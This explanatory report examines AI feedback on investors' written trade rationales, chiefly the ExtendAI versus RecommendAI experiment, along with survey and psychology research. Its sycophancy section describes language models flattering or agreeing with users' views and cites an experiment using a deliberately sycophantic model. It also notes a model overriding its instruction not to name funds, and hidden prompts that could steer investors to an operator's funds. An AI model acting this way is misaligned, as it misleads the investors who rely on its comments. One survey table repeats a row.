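# AI feedback on an investor's written reasons: its effect on portfolio choices and the limits it needs

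## What it means to give feedback on an investment rationale

Feedback on an investment rationale is a form of AI assistance for people who manage their own money. The investor writes down a planned trade and the reasons for it (the rationale), an AI system comments on that text (the feedback), and the investor decides what to do. In a recommendation, by contrast, the AI proposes specific products to hold or how much to put into each.

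The AI system is usually a large language model (LLM), such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, which learns to read and write ordinary language from large amounts of text. An LLM can respond to an investor's reason for a trade, such as "I am buying this fund because everyone will need batteries", as well as to the trade itself. Older software could calculate the risk of a list of holdings, but it could do little with a sentence like that.

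### The steps of the interaction

In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared ExtendAI, a prototype they built to comment on an investor's written plan, with an assistant that gives recommendations. The investor first reviews the available funds and writes down which holdings to increase, reduce or sell, which new funds to buy, and why. The software sends this text to an AI model along with the investor's current holdings, data on every available fund and a description of the investor's goals. The model returns the investor's text with comments in bold after each point and a paragraph on the plan as a whole. The investor can then trade, following all, some or none of the comments.

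One participant planned to put $2,000 into a technology fund "because of the AI boom". The model commented that a few large companies dominate the fund, which can make its price swing more, and suggested balancing it with other sectors or regions. The comment added a fact about the fund that the participant had not mentioned, without addressing the forecast of a boom.

The line between feedback and recommendations is blurry. When the same participant proposed a healthcare fund, the model suggested adding international healthcare funds as well. That comment identifies a class of products but no specific product. If a platform offers only one or two funds in that class, the comment comes close to naming a fund.

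### Reasoning forward and reasoning backward

Much of the case for feedback rests on whether a person reasons forward or backward. People reason forward when they apply what they know to a situation and reach their own decision, and backward when they start from a proposed answer and check it against the data. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) gives a full account of this idea, which comes from earlier work on explainable AI and decision support.

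Their own example is a pilot who cannot reach the planned destination and has to choose another airport. A recommendation system ranks the nearby airports and proposes up to three for the pilot to check. The alternative system flags possible problems at each airport, such as a wet runway, even during normal flight, and leaves the pilot to compare the airports.

The same contrast applies to a portfolio. An investor who reads "buy fund X" tends to ask whether anything is wrong with X, and may never ask what the portfolio lacks. Starting with "I need this money in ten years, and most of it is already in American shares" gives the investor a standard for judging any fund. The investor may also know things the model does not, such as a plan to buy a house or a large holding of an employer's shares. Reicherts and colleagues note that people often struggle to combine a finished recommendation with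 facts outside the system's data.

Designers of recommendation systems have tried to encourage forward reasoning by withholding the recommendation until the user has made a first decision. Zhang and colleagues point out that users then get no help with that first decision and tend to dislike the procedure. Feedback on a rationale also comes after the user's own decision, but it helps with that decision instead of offering a competing recommendation.

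This kind of feedback has drawbacks. The investor has to do the writing, and comments that follow the text point by point may never mention a region or an industry that the investor did not think of. Forward reasoning can also be poor reasoning if it starts from a false premise, and a model that improves each sentence of a bad plan may not correct the plan itself.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, distinguish robo-advisors from advice-only systems. A robo-advisor turns a customer's characteristics into a portfolio and may also carry out the trades and rebalance the holdings later. Advice-only systems inform or recommend but leave the customer to choose and act. Feedback tools are advice-only systems.

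### Terms from finance

People who use a tool that comments on portfolios may not know the vocabulary. Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues (2025), in *Investors in the United States*, surveyed 2,861 Americans with investments outside retirement accounts. Respondents answered an average of 5.3 of 11 knowledge questions correctly, and 31% owned exchange-traded funds.

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) pools investors' money in shares, bonds or other assets, and investors trade it on an exchange as they would a share. Buying an ETF that follows the S&P 500 index, for instance, gives an investor a small stake in about 500 large American companies. Diversification means spreading money over assets that do not rise and fall together. Someone who owns government bonds as well as airline shares is less exposed to a jump in fuel prices than someone who owns only airline shares.

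Volatility is how widely returns vary around their average, and analysts usually measure it as the standard deviation of yearly returns. If a fund returns 6% a year on average with a volatility of 15%, and its returns follow a bell curve, then about two years in three will end between a 9% loss and a 21% gain.

Correlation measures how closely two holdings move together, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (in step). It determines how much diversification a second holding brings. For money split equally between two funds that each have a volatility of 20%, with correlation ρ between them, the volatility of the whole is

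20% × √((1 + ρ) / 2).

With a correlation of 0, the result is about 14%. With a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for two funds full of the same American technology companies, it is 19.5%, so the second fund removes almost none of the risk. The number of funds in a portfolio is therefore a poor measure of its safety. Reicherts and colleagues cite research in which inexperienced investors overlook correlation and believe their portfolios are more diversified than they are.

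An investor profile sets out the goals, time horizon and tolerance for loss used to judge a portfolio. ExtendAI used the profile of a rather cautious 40-year-old with a stable job and a horizon of about ten years, who wanted to invest across different regions and industries. An all-share portfolio might suit that person but could be a serious mistake for someone who needs the money within a year.

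The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk. It is expected return minus the risk-free rate, divided by volatility. If safe government debt pays 3%, a fund with an expected return of 7% and a volatility of 16% has a Sharpe ratio of (7 − 3) / 16 = 0.25, while a fund with an expected return of 5% and a volatility of 5% has a ratio of (5 − 3) / 5 = 0.4. The second fund offers more expected return above the risk-free rate per unit of volatility, but an investor with decades to wait may still prefer the first for its higher expected return. The ratio also depends on forecasts of return and volatility, which can be badly wrong.

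Fund fees compound, so their effect is larger than the yearly percentage suggests. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's guide *Understanding Fees* gives the example of $100,000 growing at 4% a year for 20 years. The investor ends with about $208,000 if the annual fee is 0.25%, $198,000 if it is 0.50%, and $179,000 if it is 1%. If two funds follow the same index and differ only in cost, the more expensive one is a dominated product, meaning it returns less than the other whatever the market does.

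### System prompts and sycophancy

The operator of a feedback tool controls the model partly through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's text and that the user normally does not see. ExtendAI's system prompt gave the model the role of a "critical financial advisor", fixed the investor profile and made the balance between return and risk the main criterion for comments. Different instructions could have prioritized fees or the operator's own funds, and the investor would have seen only the resulting comments.

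Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise what the user already thinks. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, traces the worry to a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training strengthens the kinds of answer they rate highly, so the model learns to agree if raters prefer agreement. An investor who writes enthusiastically about a scheme that promises 40% a year and no volatility might then get a milder warning than one who asks a neutral question. Models differ in how sycophantic they are, but the risk is present whenever they give feedback on a rationale, because they always read the investor's opinion before commenting.

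### How many private investors use AI

Survey figures for AI use among private investors range from 14% to about 80%. Greubel and colleagues cite *AI and Investing*, a June 2026 survey that the polling firm Opinium conducted with the Investment Association, the trade body of British fund managers. YouGov surveyed Americans in the same month. Two regulators have also published figures: the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, and France's Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF).

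The rest come from companies that sell investment services. The newest is SoFi's *AI investing survey 2026* (2026), and *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025), from the broker eToro, covered the most countries. *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions*, in International Adviser, reported a study by the asset manager Fidelity International. *AI is changing how investors research, not who they trust* (2026), in InvestmentNews, reported one by the bank HSBC.

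| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | Less experienced investors among 666 UK residents aged 18–40 who invest or might; July 2026 | Ever having used AI for help with investing | 4 in 5 |
| FCA | Less experienced investors among 666 UK residents aged 18–40 who invest or might; July 2026 | Ever having used AI for help with investing | 4 in 5 |
| HSBC, in InvestmentNews | Affluent US investors; published June 2026 | Using AI for financial and investment tasks | 57% |
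| Opinium | 836 UK retail investors; June 2026 | Ever having used AI for information on investing | 54% |
| AMF | Holders of investments in a survey of 2,120 French adults; autumn 2025 | Using AI at least occasionally to guide or change investments | 41% |
| Fidelity, in International Adviser | UK retail investors, part of a study of 13,000 people; 2026 | Using generative AI to support investment decisions | 23% |
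| eToro | 11,000 retail investors in 13 countries; published October 2025 | Using AI tools to pick or alter investments | 19% |
| YouGov | 854 US investors without a current adviser; June 2026 | Using AI to learn about products or strategies | 14% |

The wording of the question probably explains much of the spread. Surveys generally report higher figures when they ask whether someone has ever looked up investing information with AI than when they ask whether AI helps them choose investments. The figures also depend on who was surveyed. The AMF's 41% covers people who hold investments; among all French adults, 11% named AI as a source of information before investing. The highest figure, the FCA's 4 in 5, covers only less experienced investors aged 18 to 40, and the 75% from SoFi comes from a company that sells investment services, so neither is a safe estimate for private investors in general.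 Opinium's 54% is a reasonable middle figure for Britain, but it does not measure the share who let AI choose. Opinium also reports that 43% of investors would use AI when deciding where to invest, which is a measure of intentions.

Investors' use of AI and their trust in it vary more consistently with age than with anything else. Opinium found that 78% of investors aged 18 to 34 had used AI for investing information, against 22% of those aged 55 and over. Fidelity asked a narrower question and found 36% and 5% for the same age groups. In Opinium's survey, 68% of the youngest group trusted chatbots for investment guidance, compared with 45% of all investors.

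None of these surveys covered written rationales. The closest use they covered was checking a decision the investor already had in mind. In Opinium's survey, 12% used AI to sense-check their own decisions, about as many as used it to explain financial terms. In HSBC's, nearly a quarter of the AI users asked it for a second opinion before deciding, but only 7% of respondents called AI the most influential factor in their latest investment decision. Some investors already ask AI for something like feedback, though probably without first setting out their reasons in full.

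### Change, improvement and steering

Saying that feedback "works" can mean that the portfolio changed, that it became better for the investor, or that it moved toward a product someone wanted to sell. People easily confuse these claims.

Suppose an investor plans to put everything into one technology ETF but, after reading the feedback, moves a third of the money into a global share fund that charges 0.9% a year. Whether this improves the portfolio depends on the investor's profile and the alternatives. The money now relies less on one industry, which suits a cautious person, but a fund with the same holdings might charge 0.2%. If the company behind the tool earns a commission on the more expensive fund, the feedback may have helped the company make a sale as well as helping the investor diversify.

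A large change can make a portfolio worse, and good feedback should change a sound plan little or not at all. A product the operator wants to sell may be the best one available, and in that case steering the investor toward it does no harm.

Change, improvement and steering each require different evidence. Comparing an investor's first plan with the final trades measures change, although some investors would have changed their minds without any feedback. Measuring improvement requires a standard that fits the investor's profile. The next year's return is a poor standard, since a reckless bet can pay off and a careful plan can lose money. Reicherts and colleagues measured change by counting the funds in the final trades that were missing from the original plan, and measured improvement separately by how evenly the portfolio was spread across countries and sectors. To detect steering, a researcher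 has to vary which product the tool favours and check whether investors' choices follow, so Greubel and colleagues randomized which of two funds their chatbot promoted.

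## The experiment that compared feedback with recommendations

Reicherts and colleagues ran the most direct test of feedback on an investor's rationale. They compared ExtendAI, which gives such feedback, with RecommendAI, which proposes funds. Twenty-one people used both. With ExtendAI, their portfolios gained slightly more countries on average, but they took about twice as long, and 11 of the 21 preferred RecommendAI. The experiment had too few participants to establish that either assistant led to better portfolios.

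### The task and the participants

The researchers built a simulated trading platform with 31 ETFs that held only shares. They aimed for one fund for each major region, industry and investing theme, so that participants would choose between categories rather than near-identical funds. The experiment therefore did not test whether feedback helps an investor avoid an expensive fund when a cheaper equivalent is available.

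Each participant managed money for the cautious 40-year-old in the investor profile, in three steps dated August 2024, August 2026 and August 2028. They received $10,000 to invest at each step, and in the two later steps they could also reinvest the proceeds of sales. In the first step they worked without AI, to get used to the platform. Eleven people were then randomly assigned to use RecommendAI in 2026 and ExtendAI in 2028, and ten to use them in the opposite order. The random order keeps practice, or an eventful year in the simulated market, from systematically favouring one assistant.

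Both assistants ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and used the same information, except that RecommendAI did not need a written plan. When participants clicked a button, it suggested two to four funds, with a short reason for each and a rough idea of how much to buy. Participants could consult the assistant only once per step and could not trade until it had replied. The researchers instructed ExtendAI not to recommend specific funds, but it occasionally named one as an alternative, so the two assistants differed less than the researchers had intended.

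The researchers invented the news and price changes in the experiment, because real past prices would have let participants rely on memory, for instance of the technology boom early in the pandemic. They wrote articles about technological breakthroughs, supply problems and rising demand for certain products, then adjusted each fund's price to fit. An investment banker with more than ten years' experience checked that the articles and prices were plausible.

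The team first recruited on Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for studies, but four of the first five recruits could not adequately answer questions about their own experience with ETFs. The team then recruited through its own mailing lists and acquaintances. The final group of 16 men and 5 women had an average age of 30. Sixteen held graduate degrees, 11 lived in Germany, and 18 had invested in ETFs, for an average of four and a half years.

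The participants probably knew more than most private investors, judging by Lin and colleagues' survey. A novice might need feedback more or understand it less. People who know the researchers may also rate a prototype generously. Each participant received a €30 voucher, so a bad portfolio cost them nothing.

### Changes in the portfolios

The researchers measured diversification by counting the countries in each portfolio and calculating how far the money was from an equal split across countries and across 11 sectors. In the table, a negative change in unevenness means the portfolio moved closer to an equal split.

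| Average per participant (standard deviation in brackets) | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Countries added | 3.00 (5.93) | 2.33 (4.25) |
| Change in unevenness across countries | −0.73 (1.21) | −0.37 (1.14) |
| Change in unevenness across sectors | −0.28 (1.74) | −0.35 (1.50) |
| Trades made | 5.19 (2.40) | 5.95 (3.46) |
| Funds inspected, out of 31 | 19.67 (9.23) | 12.86 (8.79) |
| Minutes spent | 17.46 (6.03) | 8.56 (3.37) |

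ExtendAI did better on both country measures, and RecommendAI did slightly better on sectors. The standard deviations for the number of countries are almost twice the average gain, so some portfolios must have changed far more than others.

A 95% confidence interval gives a rough range for the average gain in a larger group of similar people. For 21 participants it is the average plus or minus 2.09 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √21. For ExtendAI that gives

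3.00 ± 2.09 × 5.93 / √21 = 3.0 ± 2.7,

or between 0.3 and 5.7 countries. For RecommendAI the result is 2.3 ± 1.9, or between 0.4 and 4.3. The two ranges overlap almost completely.

The same people used both assistants, so a paired test can find a significant difference even when the intervals overlap. The precision of that test depends on how strongly people's results with the two assistants are correlated. If they are uncorrelated, the interval for ExtendAI's advantage runs from about −2.7 to 4.0 countries. Even if they are perfectly correlated, the most favourable case, the advantage of 0.67 countries is only 1.8 times its standard error, and it would have to be about 2.1 times to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The difference therefore could not be significant in a standard paired test, whatever the individual results were.

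In total, participants added 63 countries with ExtendAI and 49 with RecommendAI. A typical emerging-markets fund holds shares from about two dozen countries, so one person buying such a fund could account for the whole difference of 14.

The evidence for ExtendAI is somewhat stronger on how evenly people spread their money across countries. The average improvement was 0.73 ± 0.55 with ExtendAI and 0.37 ± 0.52 with RecommendAI, and only the first range excludes zero. However, the difference between the assistants would be significant only if each person's two results had a correlation of about 0.77 or more. That seems unlikely, since someone who had already spread their money widely in 2026 had less left to fix in 2028. For sectors, the average improvements with the two assistants were nearly the same, and neither was clearly different from zero.

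These results are compatible with an advantage of four countries for ExtendAI or of two for RecommendAI, so they don't show that the assistants are equally good.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of either assistant from the effect of new money and practice, because everyone had an assistant in the second and third steps. The average portfolio held 5.5 funds after the first step, 7.5 after the second and 8.9 after the third, but participants had another $10,000 to invest each time, and many would presumably have bought new funds without any AI.

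The measures capture only part of a portfolio's quality. A fund that follows the world's share markets in proportion to their size has more than half of its money in American companies, so a scale based on equal weights would give it a lower score, although many advisers consider it a sound choice for a long-term investor. The measures also leave out fees, volatility and correlation. Two portfolios can cover the same number of countries and sectors while one costs several times as much to hold.

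Reicherts and colleagues reported averages and standard deviations but ran no significance tests, explaining that the study was exploratory. That was reasonable for a prototype with 21 users and a task with no objectively correct answer. But they go beyond these statistics when they describe ExtendAI as more effective and infer that participants understood the weaknesses of their portfolios better because they made fewer trades with it. The difference is less than one trade per person, and RecommendAI's instructions required it to suggest at least two funds that the participant did not own, which may have prompted extra purchases.

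Zhang and Reicherts (2025), two members of the team, call the work a "first exploratory study" in their short position paper, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*. They also write that it confirms their earlier findings, from other kinds of AI, that incremental support can work better than finished solutions. The portfolio results are compatible with that view but too imprecise to confirm it.

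### Why 23% and 45% are not comparable

The researchers also estimated how much each assistant influenced the trades. With ExtendAI, 23% of the trades involved a fund missing from the participant's written plan. With RecommendAI, 45% of the trades matched one of the assistant's suggestions. These percentages measure different things, so they don't mean that recommendations had twice the influence.

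The 23% figure compares participants' choices with what they intended to do and counts only new funds, so it misses some effects of feedback. Suppose someone plans to buy a technology fund, a clean energy fund and a healthcare fund, reads that all three are concentrated in a few companies, and then buys half as much of the technology fund and no clean energy at all. The measure misses this large change because the portfolio contains no new fund. It may also count purchases that the feedback didn't cause, since a participant may notice an attractive fund while trading and buy it for reasons unrelated to the comments.

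There was no earlier plan to compare with for the 45%, so a match counts as influence even if the participant would have bought the fund anyway. One participant said that most of RecommendAI's suggestions were things "I also had thought about before". The assistant also advised people on funds they already held, so some matches may be people buying more of those funds. The figure therefore probably overstates how many trades the recommendations caused, although a suggestion can also influence someone who buys a different fund.

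Both percentages come from rounded averages per person, 1.2 of 5.2 trades with ExtendAI and 2.7 of 6 with RecommendAI. Across the whole group, that is about 25 of 109 trades and 57 of 125. Because the calculation pools everyone's trades, people who made many trades affect the percentages more than people who made two or three.

In a fair comparison, every participant would write down a plan before seeing either assistant's output. The researchers could then count new purchases, cancelled purchases and changed amounts in the same way for both assistants. Requiring a plan would alter RecommendAI, though, since part of its appeal is that it comes before the user has done any planning.

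### The missing group that only wrote

With ExtendAI, participants wrote out a plan with their reasons and then read comments on it. Either step might help an investor, but no group in the experiment wrote out reasons without receiving comments, so the results cannot show which step mattered.

Writing out one's reasons might have a considerable effect by itself. Zhang and Reicherts compare it to "rubber-duck debugging", in which programmers explain their code to a toy duck to find a mistake. If writing produced most of the benefit, a platform could get it with an empty text box, without paying for a model or risking bad comments. If the model's comments produced most of it, the text box would mainly be a way to give the model information.

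The timings suggest that participants gave the comments only a small part of their attention. With ExtendAI, people spent an average of 8.4 minutes writing and began trading 1.8 minutes after the feedback arrived. With RecommendAI, they began 2.1 minutes after seeing the recommendations. Apart from the writing, a session with ExtendAI lasted about nine minutes, almost the same as an entire session with RecommendAI.

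The extra time is the clearest difference in the experiment. The gap of nearly nine minutes is more than four times its standard error, whatever the correlation between a person's two timings. Participants also inspected about seven more funds with ExtendAI. They probably did much of this while working out what to write, because they started trading so soon after receiving the comments. The longer search may therefore have improved some plans before the model received them.

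The experiment compared a slow procedure that required preparation with a quick one that did not. For someone deciding whether to build such a tool, this matters more than the small difference in countries, because a platform that made its customers spend eight minutes studying the funds before it showed them a recommendation might do as well as ExtendAI, or better.

### Confidence before the outcome and satisfaction after it

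The task had no correct portfolio to compare choices with, so Reicherts and colleagues used participants' own judgments as a rough measure of decision quality. Participants rated how well informed and how confident they felt before learning how their investments had performed over the next two simulated years, and how satisfied they were afterward. The researchers gave percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of people.

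| Participants who agreed, out of 21 | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Felt well informed | 15 | 15 |
| Felt confident before seeing the outcome | 14 | 18 |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the outcome | 14 | 9 |
| Considered the assistant's input | 19 | 17 |
| Found the assistant helpful | 17 | 15 |
| Gained new insights | 11 | 14 |
| Trusted the assistant | 16 | 15 |
| Would use such an assistant in reality | 16 | 18 |

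Several of these differences amount to only one or two people. The most striking is the fall from 18 confident participants to 9 satisfied ones with RecommendAI, while both numbers were 14 with ExtendAI. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied too heavily on the recommendations, or may have felt less ownership of the decision and blamed the AI when it went badly.

Both are plausible, but the two ExtendAI totals may not count the same 14 people. Some participants could have been confident and then disappointed, while others were doubtful and then pleased. The gap in satisfaction between the assistants could also be due to chance. Even if five people were satisfied only with ExtendAI and everyone else answered the same way for both assistants, chance would produce a result at least that one-sided about 6% of the time.

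A more serious problem is that the researchers made up the prices and deliberately made portfolios generally perform worse in the two later steps than in the first. Participants' satisfaction depended partly on whether they owned the funds that did well in the simulation. Both assistants concentrated on diversification and long-term prospects, but the results covered only two years of a ten-year horizon. A sensible recommendation could easily look bad under those conditions. One participant ignored a suggestion to hold an S&P 500 fund because the news described a falling market, which was reasonable in the simulation but a poor test of advice for a long-term investor.

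The questions about feeling informed, confident and satisfied come from an experiment in which they made more sense. In *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience* (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2014), students in Zurich chose one of five financial products after reading how often different returns occurred. They then drew 130 random yearly returns from the same distribution and chose again. In the main experiment, 51% of the 105 students changed their choice, and about twice as many moved to a riskier product as to a safer one. Each student's pay depended on one of the two choices and a new random return.

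Bradbury and colleagues used these ratings because they, too, had no objective standard for the right amount of risk. They reasoned that investors who understand a risk can better anticipate how they will react to the result. Their students knew the odds and had real money at stake. Users of ExtendAI and RecommendAI faced an unknown distribution of returns and risked none of their own money, so their disappointment is weaker evidence of whether they had understood the risk.

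Satisfaction after an outcome can be misleading even when the odds are clear. *Once bitten, twice shy*, by Marcatto, Cosulich and Ferrante, reports experiments in which people sometimes made a good choice but had bad luck. Nearly half of those who felt regret then switched from the option they had recognized as the best to a worse one. An investor's dissatisfaction with a recommendation is therefore not good evidence that the recommendation was bad.

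### What users liked about each assistant

Participants who preferred RecommendAI valued its speed and definite suggestions. One compared it to "a friend who is deep into finance" mentioning a healthcare fund, which the participant would quickly consider and then buy. Others said the recommendations pointed them to funds they had not thought of. RecommendAI gave them somewhere to start, which ExtendAI could not do because it needed a plan to comment on.

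Participants who preferred ExtendAI often said that it left them in control. One liked that it supplied information for the decision and "didn't just tell me, 'This is what you should do'". Another admitted following RecommendAI "without thinking too much about it". Some found comments on their own text easier to check than a ready-made list of funds, and one reported reading ExtendAI's replies carefully but skimming the recommendations.

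The feedback sometimes gave participants modest but useful help with a choice they were already making. One participant was considering two funds related to biotechnology and had meant to choose only one. ExtendAI pointed out that the funds had different focuses and suggested diversifying, which the participant had not considered.

Reicherts and colleagues describe a tension between advice that people can act on and advice that leaves room for their own reasoning. A specific suggestion is easy to follow, even without thinking. General comments leave more room for reasoning, but people can be unsure how to act on them. One participant read that there were concerns about the chosen funds and "didn't know, how can I start with the feedback", but still preferred ExtendAI overall.

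The tension affected participants differently. One said they reflected more with RecommendAI than with ExtendAI. Another found the recommendations more work because each came with claims to check, while ExtendAI's comments needed only a "small check". The effort of using an assistant therefore depends on when the user does the thinking as well as how much they write. ExtendAI's average score on a standard mental workload questionnaire was slightly higher, at 57 points against 52.5 for RecommendAI, though individual scores varied by about 15 points around those averages.

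Participants often gave ExtendAI little credit for new ideas, even though more of them considered its input and found it helpful. The researchers suspect its influence was too subtle for people to notice, but there may also have been less influence to notice. Some participants complained that the comments came after they had made up their minds, or mostly confirmed what they already believed.

Reicherts and colleagues infer from the even split in preferences that there are two groups of users, one that welcomes ready-made recommendations and one that wants to stay involved. The order in which people used the assistants could also explain the split. Fifteen of the 21 participants preferred the assistant they used first (seven of the ten who started with ExtendAI and eight of the eleven who started with RecommendAI). If order made no difference, a result at least that uneven would occur about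 one time in thirteen, so this too could be chance. But the first assistant dealt with a portfolio that had more obvious gaps, which may have made it seem more useful.

The answers about future use also suggest that people did not divide sharply into two groups. Eighteen of the 21 said they would use something like RecommendAI and 16 said the same of ExtendAI, so at least 13 said they would use both. A platform might do better to offer feedback and recommendations at different moments than to sort its customers into two types.

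An experiment with airline pilots by Zhang and colleagues gives some support for combining feedback with recommendations. As Zhang and Reicherts summarize it, pilots accepted continuous hints about nearby airports more readily than recommendations and relied less on wrong advice, while taking about as long to decide. They decided faster only when they had both the hints and a recommendation, because the hints made the recommendation easier to check. Pilots are highly trained, and choosing an airport differs from choosing funds, so the result is a reason to test a combined investment tool but doesn't show that one would work.

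In a longer series of studies that includes the pilot research, the same group found that people relied more on AI recommendations over time, even when the sessions were short and spread out. Participants in the investment experiment used each assistant only once. They had just spent 18 minutes studying the funds without help, opening 29 of the 31 on average. Reicherts and colleagues acknowledge that this preparation may have reduced overreliance on RecommendAI. With regular use, the difference between the assistants might grow as people stop checking recommendations, or shrink as they tire of writing and submit a single hurried sentence.

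### Replications and related experiments

Nobody appears to have published a replication or a larger follow-up by early December 2026. Zhang's publication list at fortiss, the Munich research institute where three of the team worked, has no entry after April 2025, although it may omit work done elsewhere. The experiment also used a 2024 model. A newer model might write better comments but also make better recommendations, so it is hard to predict which assistant would improve more.

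Larger experiments from 2026 address related questions, mostly with recommendations. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants divide pension savings among eleven products, see a portfolio recommended by one of two GPT models, and may then revise their choice. Some also see the AI's explanation for its recommendation. Because everyone chooses a portfolio first, the experiment has the baseline that was missing for RecommendAI. But the written reasons come from the AI, and participants get no feedback on their own reasons.

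*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses a similar sequence for other personal finance decisions. Participants read a scenario, pick one of four or five options, see the AI's response and submit a final answer. They do not write a rationale either. With so few options, it is easy to see whether someone switched, but participants have little room to make the partial adjustments that feedback might encourage in a real portfolio.

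Some newer studies include a group without AI, which the comparison of ExtendAI and RecommendAI lacked. *The Double-Edged Mind*, a working paper from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, reports an investment experiment with 374 people and real financial incentives. Participants had access to a chatbot, a search engine or no additional source of information. Those with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested, which is not necessarily an improvement.

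The large experiment closest to a test of feedback is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which had 1,500 participants and 30 tasks, one of which was dividing money between investments. The researchers first recorded which way each person was leaning. They then randomly assigned people to no chat, an ordinary AI chat or a chat with a model instructed to be more sycophantic, before asking for a final decision. On average across the tasks, the ordinary chat brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, even though the model's replies were measurably sycophantic. This doesn't show that people chose better, and the experiment tested conversations rather than comments on a written plan. A larger test of ExtendAI could still use the design, with two groups writing a rationale and only one receiving comments.

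## Asking for the rationale before giving feedback

Writing down reasons can change a choice even if nobody reads them. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 students five posters, of which two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three were humorous pictures. About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. The experimenter threw the reasons away and later let each student take a poster home. A painting was chosen by 14 of the 22 students who had written reasons and 20 of the 21 who had not. About three and a half weeks later, those who had written reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the other students were.

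An investment platform that asks for a rationale may influence the trade before the AI replies. Writing the rationale could slow investors down and expose gaps in their plan. It could also commit them to their first idea or push them toward whichever trade is easiest to explain.

### Evidence that writing helps

The best evidence for a benefit comes from an online experiment with 1,748 people in Britain, reported in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020). Participants answered four questions that each invite a quick wrong answer. One asks what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place (the answer is second). Some participants had to explain each answer in at least one sentence, on the same screen, before submitting it. They scored 0.40 standard deviations higher, a moderate effect, than people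 who did an unrelated writing task and then answered without explaining.

Asking people to think for at least 20 seconds per question made no measurable difference. This is only weak evidence that explaining matters more than slowing down, because 45% of the people in that group answered at least one question before the 20 seconds were up. Those who wrote explanations also took much longer, 250 seconds for the four questions against 77 in the comparison group.

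A short lesson on three common reasoning errors worked about as well as written explanations, and the sessions were almost equally long. Adding explanations to the lesson brought no clear gain. A lesson may suit a platform better because customers need not repeat it at every trade, although Isler and colleagues did not test how long the benefit lasts. Their questions also mainly test careful reading. An investor who reads a fund's description more carefully may notice that it holds the same companies as another fund, but cannot learn next year's returns that way.

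Whether explicit reasoning helps seems to depend on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that it improved performance on an analytic task and worsened it on an intuitive one. Asking investors for a written rationale might therefore help them compare fees or check for overlap between funds, which are analytic tasks, but hinder them in judging how much loss they could bear, which is partly a matter of feeling.

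### Evidence that writing can mislead

Wilson and colleagues explain the poster result by what people find easy to put into words. Students who wrote reasons named about twice as many good points as bad ones for the humorous posters, while the numbers were closer for the paintings. They then rated the posters in line with those reasons. The effects were stronger among students who had taken few art courses, though the evidence for that difference was weaker.

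Two earlier experiments in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared students' judgments with expert opinion. In one, 49 students rated strawberry jams, and in the other, 243 chose college courses. In both experiments, students who analyzed their reasons agreed less with expert opinion than those who did not. In the course experiment, a third group evaluated every attribute of every course and also did worse, apparently because the options came to look more alike.

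Investors could make a similar mistake. "Because of the AI boom" is an easy reason to write, and it favours a technology fund. The case for a broad fund rests partly on correlation, which is harder to describe. But a student's first reaction to a painting is a reasonable guide to whether the student will enjoy it, whereas an investor's first reaction to a fund may be wrong, so changing it could help. The poster experiment is therefore stronger evidence that writing down reasons changes choices than that it would make portfolios worse.

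Commitment is a separate danger. In research on "escalation of commitment", people put more money into a failing project when they were responsible for starting it. However, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found only partial support for the classic 1976 experiment on personal responsibility.

A written rationale might also make a losing investment harder to sell. The disposition effect is investors' tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. *Looking for someone to blame* reports an experiment in which raising investors' cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs or self-image, strengthened this tendency for individual shares. For mutual funds, where investors can blame a manager, it strengthened the opposite tendency, to sell losers. An index ETF has no manager picking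 shares, so dissonance could strengthen either tendency there.

### Being asked to justify a decision

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that people may have to justify their decisions to someone else. They can be accountable for how they made a decision (process accountability) or for its result (outcome accountability). Asking investors for a rationale resembles process accountability, although a language model is probably a less demanding audience than an employer.

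Early findings on accountability were encouraging. *Separating Real Incentives and Accountability* (Vieider, 2008) found that accountability made people less likely to reverse their preference when the same choice was worded differently, while money incentives had no such effect. *The effect of accountability on loss aversion* (Vieider, 2009) found that accountability also reduced loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. *Risk-taking for others under accountability* (Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider, 2012) found the same reduction when people's choices also affected someone else.

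Later attempts to reproduce this work have had poor results. Schulz-Hardt and Rollwage (2023) ran three experiments on loss aversion and found no effect of accountability. The third closely followed Vieider's 2009 procedure with almost twice as many participants. Another well-known result, from 1992, was that process accountability makes people less likely to keep putting money into a failing investment. FORRT's replication database entry *Deescalation strategies* lists one attempt to repeat it, which failed. A platform therefore has little basis for telling customers that writing down their reasons will reduce their loss aversion.

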